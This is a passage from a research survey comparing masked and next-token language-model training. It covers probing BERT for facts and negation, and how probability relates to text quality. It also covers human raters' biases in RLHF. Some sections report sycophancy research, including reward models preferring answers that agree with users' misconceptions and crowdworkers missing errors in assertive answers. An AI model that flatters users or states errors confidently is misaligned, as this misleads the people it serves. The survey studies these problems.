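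Their smaller experiments show how much the details of masked training matter. They measured grammar with BLiMP, a test in which the model has to pick the correct one of two nearly identical sentences. Lowering the average masking rate from 50 to 36 per cent raised accuracy from 77.9 to 79.1 per cent. In another setting, leaving out one factor of the theoretically correct loss raised accuracy from 68 to 78 per cent, though in a single run. The test hides one token at a time, so it probably favours models trained with few tokens hidden. Any comparison of masked and left-to-right training compares particular recipes, and the masked recipe has more settings that can be chosen badly.

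### Prediction loss and school mathematics

Most of these studies report the loss on new text or use it to choose between methods. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the method with the lowest loss is also the most useful, comparing next-token prediction with masked diffusion and two other kinds of diffusion.

One of these, Duo, is trained on text where some tokens have been replaced with random ones from the vocabulary instead of blanks, as BERT's training occasionally does. It has to recover the original text without being told which tokens are wrong. When Duo writes, it can change the same token several times, whereas an ordinary masked diffusion model can't correct a token once it has filled it in. The other, Eso-LM, is a variant of masked diffusion that reuses earlier calculations, which makes it faster but somewhat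 less accurate at prediction.

The researchers trained models of many sizes with five computing budgets, using the same text and the same basic network. They then estimated how much more computing each method needs to match the loss of next-token prediction:

| Method | Computing needed, relative to next-token prediction |
|---|---|
| Masked diffusion, simplified loss | about 14 times |
| Masked diffusion, standard loss | about 16 times |
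| Duo | about 23 times |
| Eso-LM | about 32 times |

The simplified loss omits the division by the masking rate during training, but the researchers included it when measuring the result. The figures for the diffusion methods are all based on upper bounds, which Turok and colleagues had found to exaggerate the gap for masked diffusion. Sahoo and colleagues also warn that different kinds of diffusion have different bounds, so the true gap between Duo and masked diffusion may not exactly match the measured one.

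They next trained one model of each kind with 1.7 billion parameters on the same 2.1 trillion tokens. On six multiple-choice tests of common sense and reading, where the model picks the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, next-token prediction scored highest on all six. Its average was 56.9 per cent, against 46.9 for masked diffusion, 47.1 for Duo and 41.1 for Eso-LM. On one set of easy science questions, next-token prediction scored 72.7 per cent and masked diffusion 50.5.

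The ranking was different on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that models answer by writing out a solution. The researchers first fine-tuned every model on 385,000 worked examples and picked the best learning rate for each. Duo then solved 65.8 per cent of the problems, the next-token model 62.9, masked diffusion 58.8 and Eso-LM 33.4. All four wrote one token at a time from left to right, so Duo's lead did not come from revising its answers or taking more steps.

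Duo's lead over the next-token model is less certain than its lead over masked diffusion. It leads the next-token model by 2.9 percentage points, or about 38 of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.7 points, so the next-token model could have come first on another set of problems. The 7-point lead over masked diffusion is well outside that margin. Each model was trained only once, so these calculations leave out how much the scores would vary between training runs.

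Even allowing for that caution, the loss poorly predicted which of the two diffusion methods would do better at mathematics. It better predicted results on the multiple-choice tests, which score the model's probabilities directly. This makes sense because the loss averages over every token in web text, and only a few of those tokens depend on correct arithmetic.

The loss also doesn't measure speed. Sahoo and colleagues generated 1,000 samples from each of the smaller models and scored them with Llama 2, a larger next-token model. The next-token models wrote the best text but were slow. Above 200 tokens per second, a diffusion method gave the best text at a given speed. This was usually Duo, but it was Eso-LM between 400 and 600 tokens per second. Plain masked diffusion had the lowest loss of the diffusion methods but was not the best choice at any speed.

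### Converting models that already exist

A developer can generate text with a masked model without training one from scratch. In *BERT Is Already a Denoiser*, Amador Díaz López (2026) used the original BERT with no diffusion training. The software fills in blanks over several rounds, keeping BERT's most confident predictions each time.

BERT restores hidden tokens well only when most of the text is visible. It restored 61 per cent of them correctly when 15 per cent of the tokens were hidden, 24 per cent when 60 per cent were hidden, and 5 per cent when 90 per cent were hidden. At 90 per cent, its output was also becoming repetitive. BERT's training had given it little practice with so many blanks.

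BERT also could not answer questions with this method. Amador Díaz López showed it science questions with four possible answers and asked it to write the right one into the blanks. It did worse than guessing, at 11 per cent correct, because 71 per cent of its outputs didn't match any of the four options. Ordinary masked training on about 100,000 questions with hidden answers reduced that share to 9 per cent and raised accuracy to 28 per cent. The training taught BERT to give answers in the right form but hardly any science, since with 500 test questions, 28 per cent is hard to tell apart from the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

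With the same treatment, RoBERTa-large reached 44 per cent, while the larger version of BERT reached only 30 per cent. The two have similar numbers of parameters, so the difference probably comes from RoBERTa's better pretraining. The number of blanks in the main test also depended on the length of the correct answer, which gave the models a hint.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PreDiff-LM*, turned GPT-2, a next-token model, into a masked diffusion model. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles and, as a control, trained another copy of GPT-2 from left to right on the same articles with the same amount of compute. For the medium-sized GPT-2, the control was clearly better, with a perplexity of 18.9 compared with 28.7 for the converted model. It also did better on four tests of common sense and word prediction.

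The converted GPT-2 still needed far fewer training steps to get below a perplexity of 50 than a masked diffusion model trained from scratch (8,000 compared with about 350,000), although the latter was smaller and its training differed in other ways. Keeping some of GPT-2's left-to-right processing also helped. Perplexity was 28.7 when the prompt stayed left-to-right and only the tokens being written could use text on both sides, and 34.1 when all tokens could.

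Yao and colleagues also asked a panel of two language models and one person to compare 120 pairs of samples. The panel preferred the converted model 34 per cent of the time and GPT-2 about 42 per cent of the time, and the rest were ties. This agrees with the perplexities, but a panel with only one human member can't show what people would prefer.

### How the gaps change with size

The largest models in the fully matched comparisons above had 1.7 billion parameters, while GPT-3, the model behind InstructGPT, had 175 billion. Any conclusion about models of that size requires extrapolating from these trends, which differ by task.

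Among the encoders that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained, the masked model's lead in classification grew from 2 points at 210 million parameters to almost 6 at 1 billion, while its lead in retrieval fell from 3 points to about 1. Among the Ettin models, the left-to-right lead on the third measure grew from 1.3 points at the smallest size to 8.3 at the largest. In Yao and colleagues' converted GPT-2 models, by contrast, the left-to-right lead in perplexity shrank from 14 in the small version to 2 in the large one. Their large models trained for more than twice as many steps as the medium ones, so size may not be the only cause.

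Sahoo and colleagues give the most systematic evidence on scale. They found that loss falls at a similar rate for all the methods as compute increases, which suggests that masked diffusion would keep needing about 14 times as much compute as next-token prediction at any size. But their five compute budgets span only a 17-fold range, barely wider than the 14-fold gap. Their 1.7-billion-parameter models used roughly 200 times as much compute as the largest of those budgets, and next-token prediction still led on every multiple-choice test. They did not test the mathematics result across a similar series of budgets, so their work doesn't show whether Duo's lead would grow or disappear in a larger model.

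## Tests of whether probable text is true or good text

Researchers can compare a finished model's probabilities with something it wasn't trained to match, such as a database of facts or people's opinions of a passage. These tests measure how well probability works as a stand-in for truth or quality. Researchers can't tell from these tests which part of training caused a result, because finished models differ in size, design and training text as well as in their prediction task.

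### Facts that BERT could recall

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues turned facts from existing databases into sentences with one blank, such as "Dante was born in ___". A model got a fact right if it gave the correct token the highest probability out of about 21,000 candidates. The models had no extra training for the test.

The larger version of BERT correctly completed "Adolphe Adam died in ___" with Paris, giving it a probability of 61 per cent. For "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___", it gave Rome and Florence about 17 per cent each, with Rome slightly ahead, although the correct answer is Florence. Its wrong answers were generally of the right type, such as a city for a place of birth.

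On the largest collection, which covers 41 kinds of relation, BERT was right 32 per cent of the time. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22 per cent. A system that was given generous help in matching names, and that extracted facts from the Wikipedia sentences that state them, scored 34 per cent.

BERT was right about 75 per cent of the time on one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital, but only 1.4 per cent of the time on dates of birth. It had trained on Wikipedia, which states all of these birth dates, so it had probably processed most of the answers but could not reproduce them. Kalai and colleagues later drew the same contrast between capitals and birthdays in theory.

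A correct answer doesn't prove that BERT learned the fact, and Petroni and colleagues warn that it may only have learned which words tend to appear together. Some questions also nearly give the answer away, such as "London Jazz Festival is located in ___". *CoLAKE* (2020), a paper on adding knowledge to language models, reports results on a version of the test without such questions. The smaller BERT's score fell from 32.5 to 23.3 per cent on the largest collection, and from 11.4 to 5.7 per cent on births and deaths.

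The test doesn't show that masked prediction is better than next-token prediction at learning facts. Transformer-XL, a next-token model, scored only 18 per cent on the largest collection, but it had trained on 103 million words, while BERT had trained on 3.3 billion.

BERT's top answer was more likely to be correct when the model assigned it a higher probability, so a user had more reason to trust "Paris" at 61 per cent than "Rome" at 17 per cent.

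### Adding "not" to the question

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) inserted "not" into the same questions. The larger BERT gave "fly" a probability of 61 per cent in "Birds can ___" and 74 per cent in "Birds cannot ___". The probability of "Plato" was 22 per cent after "Platonism is named after" and 79 per cent after "Platonism is not named after". These examples are extreme, since adding "not" generally lowered the probability of the original answer a little.

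The table combines the two studies' results for the larger BERT.

| Kind of fact | Right answer ranked first (Petroni and colleagues) | Same first answer after "not" (Kassner and Schütze) |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one relations, such as capitals | 74.5% | 22.7% |
| Many-to-one relations, such as native languages | 34.2% | 45.0% |
| Many-to-many relations, such as diplomatic ties | 24.3% | 54.2% |
| Questions from a reading test | 17.4% | 41.9% |
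| Dates of birth | 1.4% | 0.3% |

Adding "not" often changed BERT's first answer, sometimes sensibly. After "The capital of X is not", it predicted words such as "listed" or "known", which fits how people write, since they rarely state that a country's capital is not Paris. With dates of birth, the wording with "not" was so unusual that many predictions were nonsense.

The ranking of all the candidate words changed much less than the first answer did. In six of the eight sets of facts, the rankings with and without "not" had a correlation of about 0.85 or more. Inserting "not" usually changed the ranking less than changing the person in the question did, for instance from Einstein to Newton.

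Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, tested BERT on simple sentences about categories. In sentences such as "A robin is a ___", BERT always gave the true category a higher probability than a false one. It also did this in every negated sentence, such as "A robin is not a ___", where completing the sentence with "bird" makes it false. All the useful information came before the blank, so BERT had almost the same task as a next-token model.

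Results were better when the sentences sounded natural. The larger BERT favoured the true completion in all of Ettinger's natural negated sentences and in none of the awkward ones. This second test had only 16 sentences, by Kassner and Schütze's count, but it suggests why BERT failed the first. Hardly anyone writes "A robin is not a tree", so training a model to match existing text does little to make it rank "tree" above "bird". BERT could therefore favour false completions without doing badly at the task it was trained on. *Compositional and Lexical Semantics in RoBERTa, BERT and DistilBERT* (2020) raises a related doubt about whether such sentences reliably test BERT's ability to draw logical conclusions from negation.

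Kassner and Schütze suspected that BERT handled negation badly because negated sentences are rare in its training text. They trained a new BERT on artificial sentences, half of them negated, that described 200 subjects with 20 adjectives. The adjectives formed pairs of opposites, so a subject that was good was also not bad. The model filled the blank correctly in 90 per cent of the sentences it had trained on, but in only 20 per cent of new sentences that it could have inferred from them. Rarity can't explain this failure, because negated sentences were as common as affirmative ones in the training text.

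After further training on sentences labelled true or false, the model classified every new sentence correctly. The 20 and 100 per cent scores aren't directly comparable, because one test requires choosing an adjective and the other a yes or no. Still, a network of BERT's design could learn to tell true sentences from false ones once it had labels marking which were true, information that neither masked words nor raters' preferences record.

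All of these results concern models from 2018 and 2019. The larger BERT has 340 million parameters and was not trained on instructions or ratings, so its trouble with "not" does not show how an assistant from 2025 or 2026 would handle the word.

### A misleading word in the prompt

Kassner and Schütze also put a wrong answer in front of questions that the larger BERT had got right. It had completed "Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of ___" with Moscow. When they added "Kiev?" at the start, it gave Kiev a probability of nearly 100 per cent and Moscow 0.2 per cent. With plausible wrong answers like this one, it lost 60 per cent of its correct answers on many-to-one relations and 30 per cent on one-to-one relations. With random words, it lost only 22 and 13 per cent. The effect persisted when 20 neutral sentences, such as "Good to know", separated the wrong answer from the question.

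BERT was never trained on human ratings, yet it can reuse a word from the prompt in a way that looks like sycophancy. Text tends to stay on one topic and repeat its words, so prediction alone can teach a model to do this. A chat assistant that agrees with a user's wrong suggestion may have learned part of that habit in pretraining.

### The most probable text can be empty

A model that assigns probabilities to whole texts has a most probable output, which would also be its best if probability measured quality. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, searched for this output in next-token models that translate from English to German.

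There are far too many possible translations to check one by one. But adding a token always lowers a translation's total probability, so the software can abandon a partial translation as soon as it becomes less probable than a complete one already found. This makes an exact search possible, though slow.

A translation model gave its highest probability to an empty translation for 51.8 per cent of 2,169 sentences. For a larger and better model, the figure was 25.8 per cent. Suppose a good translation has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it. Its total probability is 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 1.2 per cent. If the model gives a 2 per cent probability to stopping immediately, the empty translation is more probable than the good one. Yet if outputs were chosen at random according to their probabilities, the translation would be empty only 2 per cent of the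 time.

Translation software had avoided the problem because its search was imperfect. It normally used beam search, which keeps only a few promising partial translations at each step. When it kept ten, it missed the most probable output for 58 per cent of sentences. Beam search scored 30.3 on BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with a human translation, while exact search scored 2.1. No one rated the translations, but measuring overlap is enough to detect a missing translation.

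Probability was much more useful for comparing translations of the same length. When Stahlberg and Byrne forced the output to match the length of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 and ordinary beam search scored 37.0. They could complete this test on only about half the sentences because searching under length limits takes much longer.

### The most probable text can be repetitive

In open-ended writing, searching for probable text tends to produce repetition. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2, a next-token model, continue web pages using several methods. They measured the perplexity of each method's continuations under GPT-2 and counted how many ended with a phrase repeated at least three times.

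| Source of the text | Perplexity | Ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 0.3% |
| Most probable token each time | 1.5 | 73.7% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.5 | 28.9% |
| Random choice by probability | 22.7 | 0.2% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.1 | 0.4% |

Beam search, used to continue a story about English-speaking unicorns, repeated the name of the National Autonomous University of Mexico until the text ended. Such loops reinforce themselves because each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable.

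Random choice has the opposite problem, producing text that is less probable than human writing. GPT-2's random outputs had a perplexity of 22.7, compared with 12.4 for human text, and the two figures would have been the same if the model had matched human writing perfectly. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the gap to the tens of thousands of unlikely tokens at each position, which together have too much probability. Once a bad one is picked, the model has to continue from a strange context. They introduced nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens, enough to cover 95 per cent of the probability in this case, and chooses randomly among them.

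Holtzman and colleagues had 20 people rate how typical each passage seemed, using 200 passages from each method. They combined these ratings with GPT-2's probabilities into a score for how hard the passages are to distinguish from human writing. Nucleus sampling scored 0.97 and plain random choice 0.67, where higher is better. The score measures variety as well as quality, so it doesn't show how much people liked the text.

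### Ratings from one end of the range to the other

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) measured how the probability of text relates to its quality. They gave GPT-2 the first 20 words of news articles and had it write 30 more tokens. They then chose 100 continuations covering a wide range of probabilities, and crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test rated them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

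The average quality of continuations rose with their probability up to a log-probability of about −58, an average of roughly 14 per cent per token, and then fell. The least probable continuations were gibberish, and the most probable ones repeated themselves or copied the prompt.

Ordinary sampling seldom produces text more probable than the turning point. Zhang and colleagues estimate that less than 0.5 per cent of GPT-2's random outputs are that probable, though they also found prompts for which the share was nearly half. Below the turning point, more probable continuations were usually better. The drop in quality above that point mainly affects software that searches for the most probable text.

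In a second experiment, raters chose between two texts of equal total probability. One was a plain random output, and the other came from software that had favoured probable tokens at every step. Raters clearly preferred the second text at one common setting, but the results at two other settings were less clear. Total probability therefore leaves out something readers care about. Two texts can have the same total even if one has evenly likely words throughout and the other has many predictable words and a few bizarre ones.

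The raters often disagreed about which of two continuations was better, with a kappa of about 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But when the researchers sent the same tasks to separate groups at midnight and at noon, both groups ranked the main methods the same way. The averages are more dependable than any individual rating, but the turning point is based on only 100 continuations and could be different for another model or kind of text.

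### Why good text isn't the most probable text

Suppose a coin comes up heads 70 per cent of the time and you flip it 100 times. The single most probable sequence is 100 heads in a row, but you would be astonished to see it. You will almost certainly get about 70 heads and 30 tails, because there are so many sequences of that kind, even though each one is far less probable than 100 heads.

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) propose in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* that text seems human when it contains close to the average amount of information for its context. They hypothesize that text with much less is dull and text with much more is hard to follow. They measure a text's information as minus the natural logarithm of its probability, which equals its total cross-entropy loss. For example, if a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the most probable sequence of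 100 flips is all heads, which contains 36 units of information. The average sequence, which good writing resembles under their hypothesis, contains 61.

One study tested whether people give higher ratings to text that carries close to the average amount of information. It used stories and news summaries written by people and by models, with eight methods for choosing the models' words. Five annotators recruited through Prolific rated each story for fluency and naturalness, or each summary for quality and accuracy. The human-written stories and the best-rated machine stories had close to the average amount of information, while the worst-rated stories tended to have much less. Texts within one standard deviation of the average also had significantly higher ratings than those outside it.

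Half of the eight methods were designed to find highly probable text, which helps explain why many of the bad stories were too probable. Zhang and colleagues deliberately included very improbable text and found plenty of bad writing there too. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid the most predictable wording because they try not to state the obvious.

Good text may need to contain an ordinary amount of information, but that isn't enough to make it good. In the earlier example, a model gave Sydney a probability of 0.5 and Canberra 0.4 as the capital of Australia. The two completed sentences contain almost the same amount of information, so the hypothesis can't be used to pick the true one. Probability is a reasonable way to filter out gibberish from text that a model produces by ordinary sampling, but it is a poor target to maximise and isn't enough to choose between two fluent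 answers.

### Using ratings to teach a masked model to score translations

Probability is an incomplete measure of quality, so developers can train a model on people's judgments instead. *BLEURT* (2020) introduced such a model for scoring translations. It takes a machine's output and a reference text written by a person, and predicts how highly people would rate the output.

BLEURT starts from BERT, which represents sentences as numbers. A second stage, as *Evaluation of Question Answering Systems* (2022) describes it, trains the model on pairs of a Wikipedia sentence and an altered version of it. Software alters the sentence by dropping words, translating it into another language and back, or having BERT fill in blanks. The model learns to predict how automatic measures such as BLEU score each pair. It trains on human ratings only in the last stage.

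The model first learns about language by predicting masked words in billions of words of text, then learns from a few thousand human ratings which differences between sentences matter to people. Without the ratings, it could learn that "he paid" and "he did not pay" are similar sentences, but it would have no direct evidence of how much a reader minds when one replaces the other. InstructGPT's reward model also learns from text first and human judgments second, but it starts from a next-token model and scores answers without a reference text.

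BLEURT achieved the best results at the time on three years of an annual contest that compares automatic scores with human assessments of translations. Those results reflect all three training stages together, so they don't show how much the ratings added. The middle stage seems to matter too. *MISMATCH* (2023) describes a later scoring model that trained on specific types of error instead of automatic scores. It used about 160,000 artificial examples, compared with BLEURT's 1.8 million, and agreed better with human judgments for every language pair in the 2018 and 2019 contests. It also took automatic scores as extra inputs, so the error types may not explain all of the improvement.

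### Whether a model's taste changes with its writing

Developers now often have one language model judge another's writing. If post-training makes a model's writing more predictable, it might also make the model prefer predictable writing as a judge. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this on two families of 7-billion-parameter next-token models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They compared the base models with versions trained on example answers, and with versions also trained on preferences through DPO.

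Each version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The researchers measured the stories' predictability by their average loss per token under the other family's base model. Post-training lowered this loss by 7 to 9 per cent for OLMo-2 and by 24 to 25 per cent for Zephyr. The whole drop came from training on example answers, which is ordinary next-token prediction on selected text. The later training on preferences, DPO, reversed a little of it.

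DPO did affect a different measure, which compared how easily each family's fully trained model and its base model could predict the same stories. By this measure, each family's style became more distinctive at every step from the base model through DPO. For OLMo-2, the step from training on example answers to DPO accounted for nearly half of the change.

To test the models as judges, the researchers gave each one 200 pairs of stories by the other family and had it predict whether the better story was A or B. They ran every pair in both orders to cancel any bias toward the first or second position. They first checked whether each judge chose a story over the same words in random order, and all of them did when asked which story was better.

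No trained judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point. The statistical upper limit on that growth was 2.7 points for a typical pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in predictability. OLMo-2's base model favoured the predictable story by only about 2.6 points, so its preference could have doubled without the experiment detecting it. Loss and a judge's choices are also measured in different units, so the study can't establish that writing changed more than taste, only that the change in writing was much easier to detect.

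The two stories in every pair came from different stages of training, and stories from later stages were more predictable. A judge that seemed to dislike predictable stories might have disliked something else about the stories from later stages. The preference data for DPO also needn't come from people, so the comparison isn't a direct test of human rating.

Some of the judges' other habits changed more clearly. When asked which story was "more creative", both base models still preferred real stories to scrambled ones, but none of the trained models reliably did. The version of Zephyr trained on example answers chose the scrambled text 87 per cent of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini think it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual". On the same question, the trained models also favoured longer stories more strongly than the base models did.

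To separate predictability from training stage, the researchers tried to get less predictable stories from a single model, the final version of Zephyr. Asking it for an improbable story had no effect. Making its word choices more random produced less predictable stories but damaged them. In one, a map shows a river, but in the next line, the river hasn't existed for centuries. The researchers also picked the least predictable of the model's ordinary stories. Of the four they read, one scored 1 out of 5 for coherence and another scored 2. The two researchers rated all the stories without knowing which were which, and preferred the more predictable one in six of eight pairs. The sample is very small, but the result agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found for ordinary sampled text.

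Before scoring individual sentences, the researchers marked the seven that broke the logic of three of these stories. Only one of the seven was among the most surprising quarter of sentences in its story, about as many as expected by chance. The most surprising sentences included openings and odd premises, such as a bill for more than a thousand cosmic surgeries. A low probability was a sign that a story might have gone wrong, but it couldn't be used to find the sentences responsible.

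## Studies of the people who give ratings

A reward model learns from whatever influenced the raters' choices, including things the raters didn't notice. The theory of RLHF takes those choices as given. Researchers have studied what influences them by changing one feature of an answer and collecting new ratings, searching old ratings for patterns, asking raters for their reasons, and checking whether people give the same answer the same score twice. The rated answers came mostly or entirely from next-token models. Raters see only the finished text, so they would presumably rate similar text from a masked diffusion model the same way.

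### What goes into an overall score

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested which faults lower an overall rating. They collected news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from four models, along with versions written by people. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important. A separate group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error, including refusing a reasonable request, repetition, factual errors, and inconsistency (misrepresenting information given in the prompt). The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score.

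Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and inconsistency also lowered it, but much less. Four kinds of error, including harmful content and poor grammar, had no measurable effect, but they were also the rarest, so raters may still mind them.

A factual error can lower a score only if the rater notices it, so the low weight on factual errors could mean that raters missed them rather than that they didn't care. People who were looking for errors also had trouble judging them separately from everything else. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some answers written for a different prompt. Over 97 per cent of the time, crowdworkers correctly scored these below the answer shown alongside. But they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though being off topic doesn't make an answer less true and the instructions said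 to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression first and then find errors to match it.

Overall scores from the crowdworkers who first checked for errors tracked those errors more closely than scores from people who only rated quality. What a rating measures therefore depends partly on what the rater has just been asked to think about, which developers can change through their instructions.

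### Confident answers with hidden errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the answers. They told the models to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" for one set of answers, "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" for another, in simple language for a third and in complex language for a fourth. A fifth set had no special instruction. They used the same four models plus Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers checked 1,500 answers for errors without seeing the instructions, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves.

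The table gives the percentage of answers in which each group found an error, leaving out answers that refused the request.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistency: crowd | Inconsistency: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |
| Simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 16.7 |
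| Complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 | 2.4 | 10.2 |

The crowd reported factual errors in cautious answers a little over half as often as the researchers did. They reported errors about a fifth as often in answers with no special instruction, and less than a tenth as often in assertive answers. A developer who had only the crowd's figures would conclude that the assertive answers were the most accurate of the five sets, although they ranked close to the bottom by the researchers' figures.

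The researchers' own figures are rough, because the 300 answers were spread over five instructions, with only about 60 for each. The difference between 12.5 and 24.6 per cent could therefore be chance, and the experiment doesn't establish that assertive answers contain more errors. The evidence is somewhat firmer for the main finding, that the gap between the crowd and the researchers was about 17 points wider for assertive answers than for cautious ones. I estimate the margin of error on that figure at roughly 15 points.

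This estimate treats the answers as independent samples. The "experts" had also designed the experiment, and they acknowledge that their judgments were not strictly unbiased.

The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and the median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking each pair for several kinds of error, which left little time to look anything up.

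Crowdworkers also gave higher overall scores to answers that sounded more assertive, with a correlation of 0.68. Cautious answers got the lowest scores. The correlation doesn't prove that tone raised the scores, because good answers may tend to sound confident. Cautious answers also had a drawback, since the models refused 24 per cent of requests when instructed to be cautious and 3.5 per cent with no instruction.

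### Answers that agree with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether an answer's agreement with the person who asked influences raters' choices. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness half of the Anthropic dataset that Siththaranjan and colleagues also used. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts the rater's choice from all 23 features at once, to estimate each feature's effect with the others held equal.

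The regression correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of the choices it had not been fitted to. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same dataset, predicted about 72 per cent, so the 23 features seem to cover most of what a reward model can learn from these choices. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the first. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win.

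Sharma and colleagues then tested human raters using 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five crowdworkers without internet access chose between an answer that explained why the user was wrong and an answer that convincingly agreed with the user. They tended to prefer the truthful answer, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. The researchers made the test deliberately hard by using a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts at each agreeing answer. The raters were judging responses to someone else's mistaken belief, so they had less reason to want agreement than a real user might.

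The reward model used to train Claude 2 did worse on some of these comparisons. It scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45 per cent of the time. The model was trained on a mixture of human and AI judgments, so these two figures are not rates for people.

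Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated cases by whether the user's claim was valid, because agreement is the right response when the user is correct. A language model graded how agreeable each answer was on a seven-step scale. The researchers took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. They did this for the Anthropic data, votes from users of the public website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

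| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or personal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate. This describes the Anthropic data reasonably well but fits Chatbot Arena less well, since voters there leaned towards agreement more strongly on invalid moral claims than on valid factual ones. Chatbot Arena voters are real users judging answers to their own prompts, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers played the part of a user. The difference is consistent with the claim by Shapira and colleagues that people who rate answers to their own prompts reward more sycophancy. But the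 datasets also differ in their prompts and models, so this is only weak evidence for the claim.

Sharma and colleagues estimated the effect of agreement with other features held equal, while these margins are raw differences, so raters may prefer a more agreeable answer because it is also clearer or more complete. Both analyses rely on a language model's labels. Their results are consistent with a modest preference for flattery that varies with who is rating and what they are rating, but don't support the claim that people always prefer it.

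### The reasons raters give

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had annotators write a justification for each choice and published about 7,000 comparisons. In their guidelines, they ranked following the prompt's instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. They told annotators to search the internet when unsure of a fact, to prefer answers that pushed back on a false premise or expressed uncertainty when a question had no definite answer, and to penalise needless length. A rater who followed these guidelines would avoid many of the errors described above.

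The written reasons are useful for finding out how annotators understood the task, but they are weaker evidence of what influenced their choices. Suppose a rater believes that Sydney is Australia's capital because the answer states it so confidently. When asked for a reason, the rater will sincerely say that the answer is correct. The choice would then be counted under correctness, with no record of the confident tone. The annotators also had a list of approved criteria in front of them, which gave them ready-made reasons to cite. So tone and flattery may have influenced many choices even if hardly anyone mentions them. A better test is to change the tone while keeping the task the same, as Hosking and colleagues did.

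Wang and colleagues also tried using the justifications to train a model that judges answers. A version trained to write a justification before naming the better answer scored 88.1 per cent on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, compared with 90.0 per cent for a version trained only to name the better answer. This may mean that the written reasons contained little extra information about what makes an answer better, but the comparison isn't conclusive, because writing a justification is also a harder task to learn.

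### A preference for familiar text

Raters may also favour wording that seems familiar. In 2025, Zhang and co-authors (not the Zhang whose team had people rate GPT-2's news articles) reported that annotators tend to prefer answers to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) write in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that Zhang and co-authors call this typicality bias.

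The consequences follow from the reweighting formula for RLHF. Suppose the learned reward is the answer's quality q(y) plus a bonus for familiarity:

r(y) = q(y) + α ln base(y)

where α measures the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula gives

ideal(y) = base(y)^(1 + αβ) × e^(βq(y)) / Z

Without the bias, the base probability has a power of one. With it, the power is 1 + αβ, which is above one whenever α is positive. If two answers are equally good, the quality terms cancel and only the powers matter. Suppose a base model gives two such answers probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent. At a power of three, their shares become

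0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³) = 0.216 / 0.280 ≈ 77 per cent

and 23 per cent. The less common answer loses nearly half its share, although no rater thinks it is worse.

A small bias is enough to do this when the pressure is strong. The table shows how often raters would have to choose the more familiar of these two answers, and what share that answer would end up with at a pressure of 10, which matches the default setting in the DPO paper.

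| Strength of bias, α | Raters choosing the familiar answer | Power, 1 + αβ | Its final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 50.5% | 1.5 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 51.0% | 2 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 52.0% | 3 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 55.1% | 6 | 92% |

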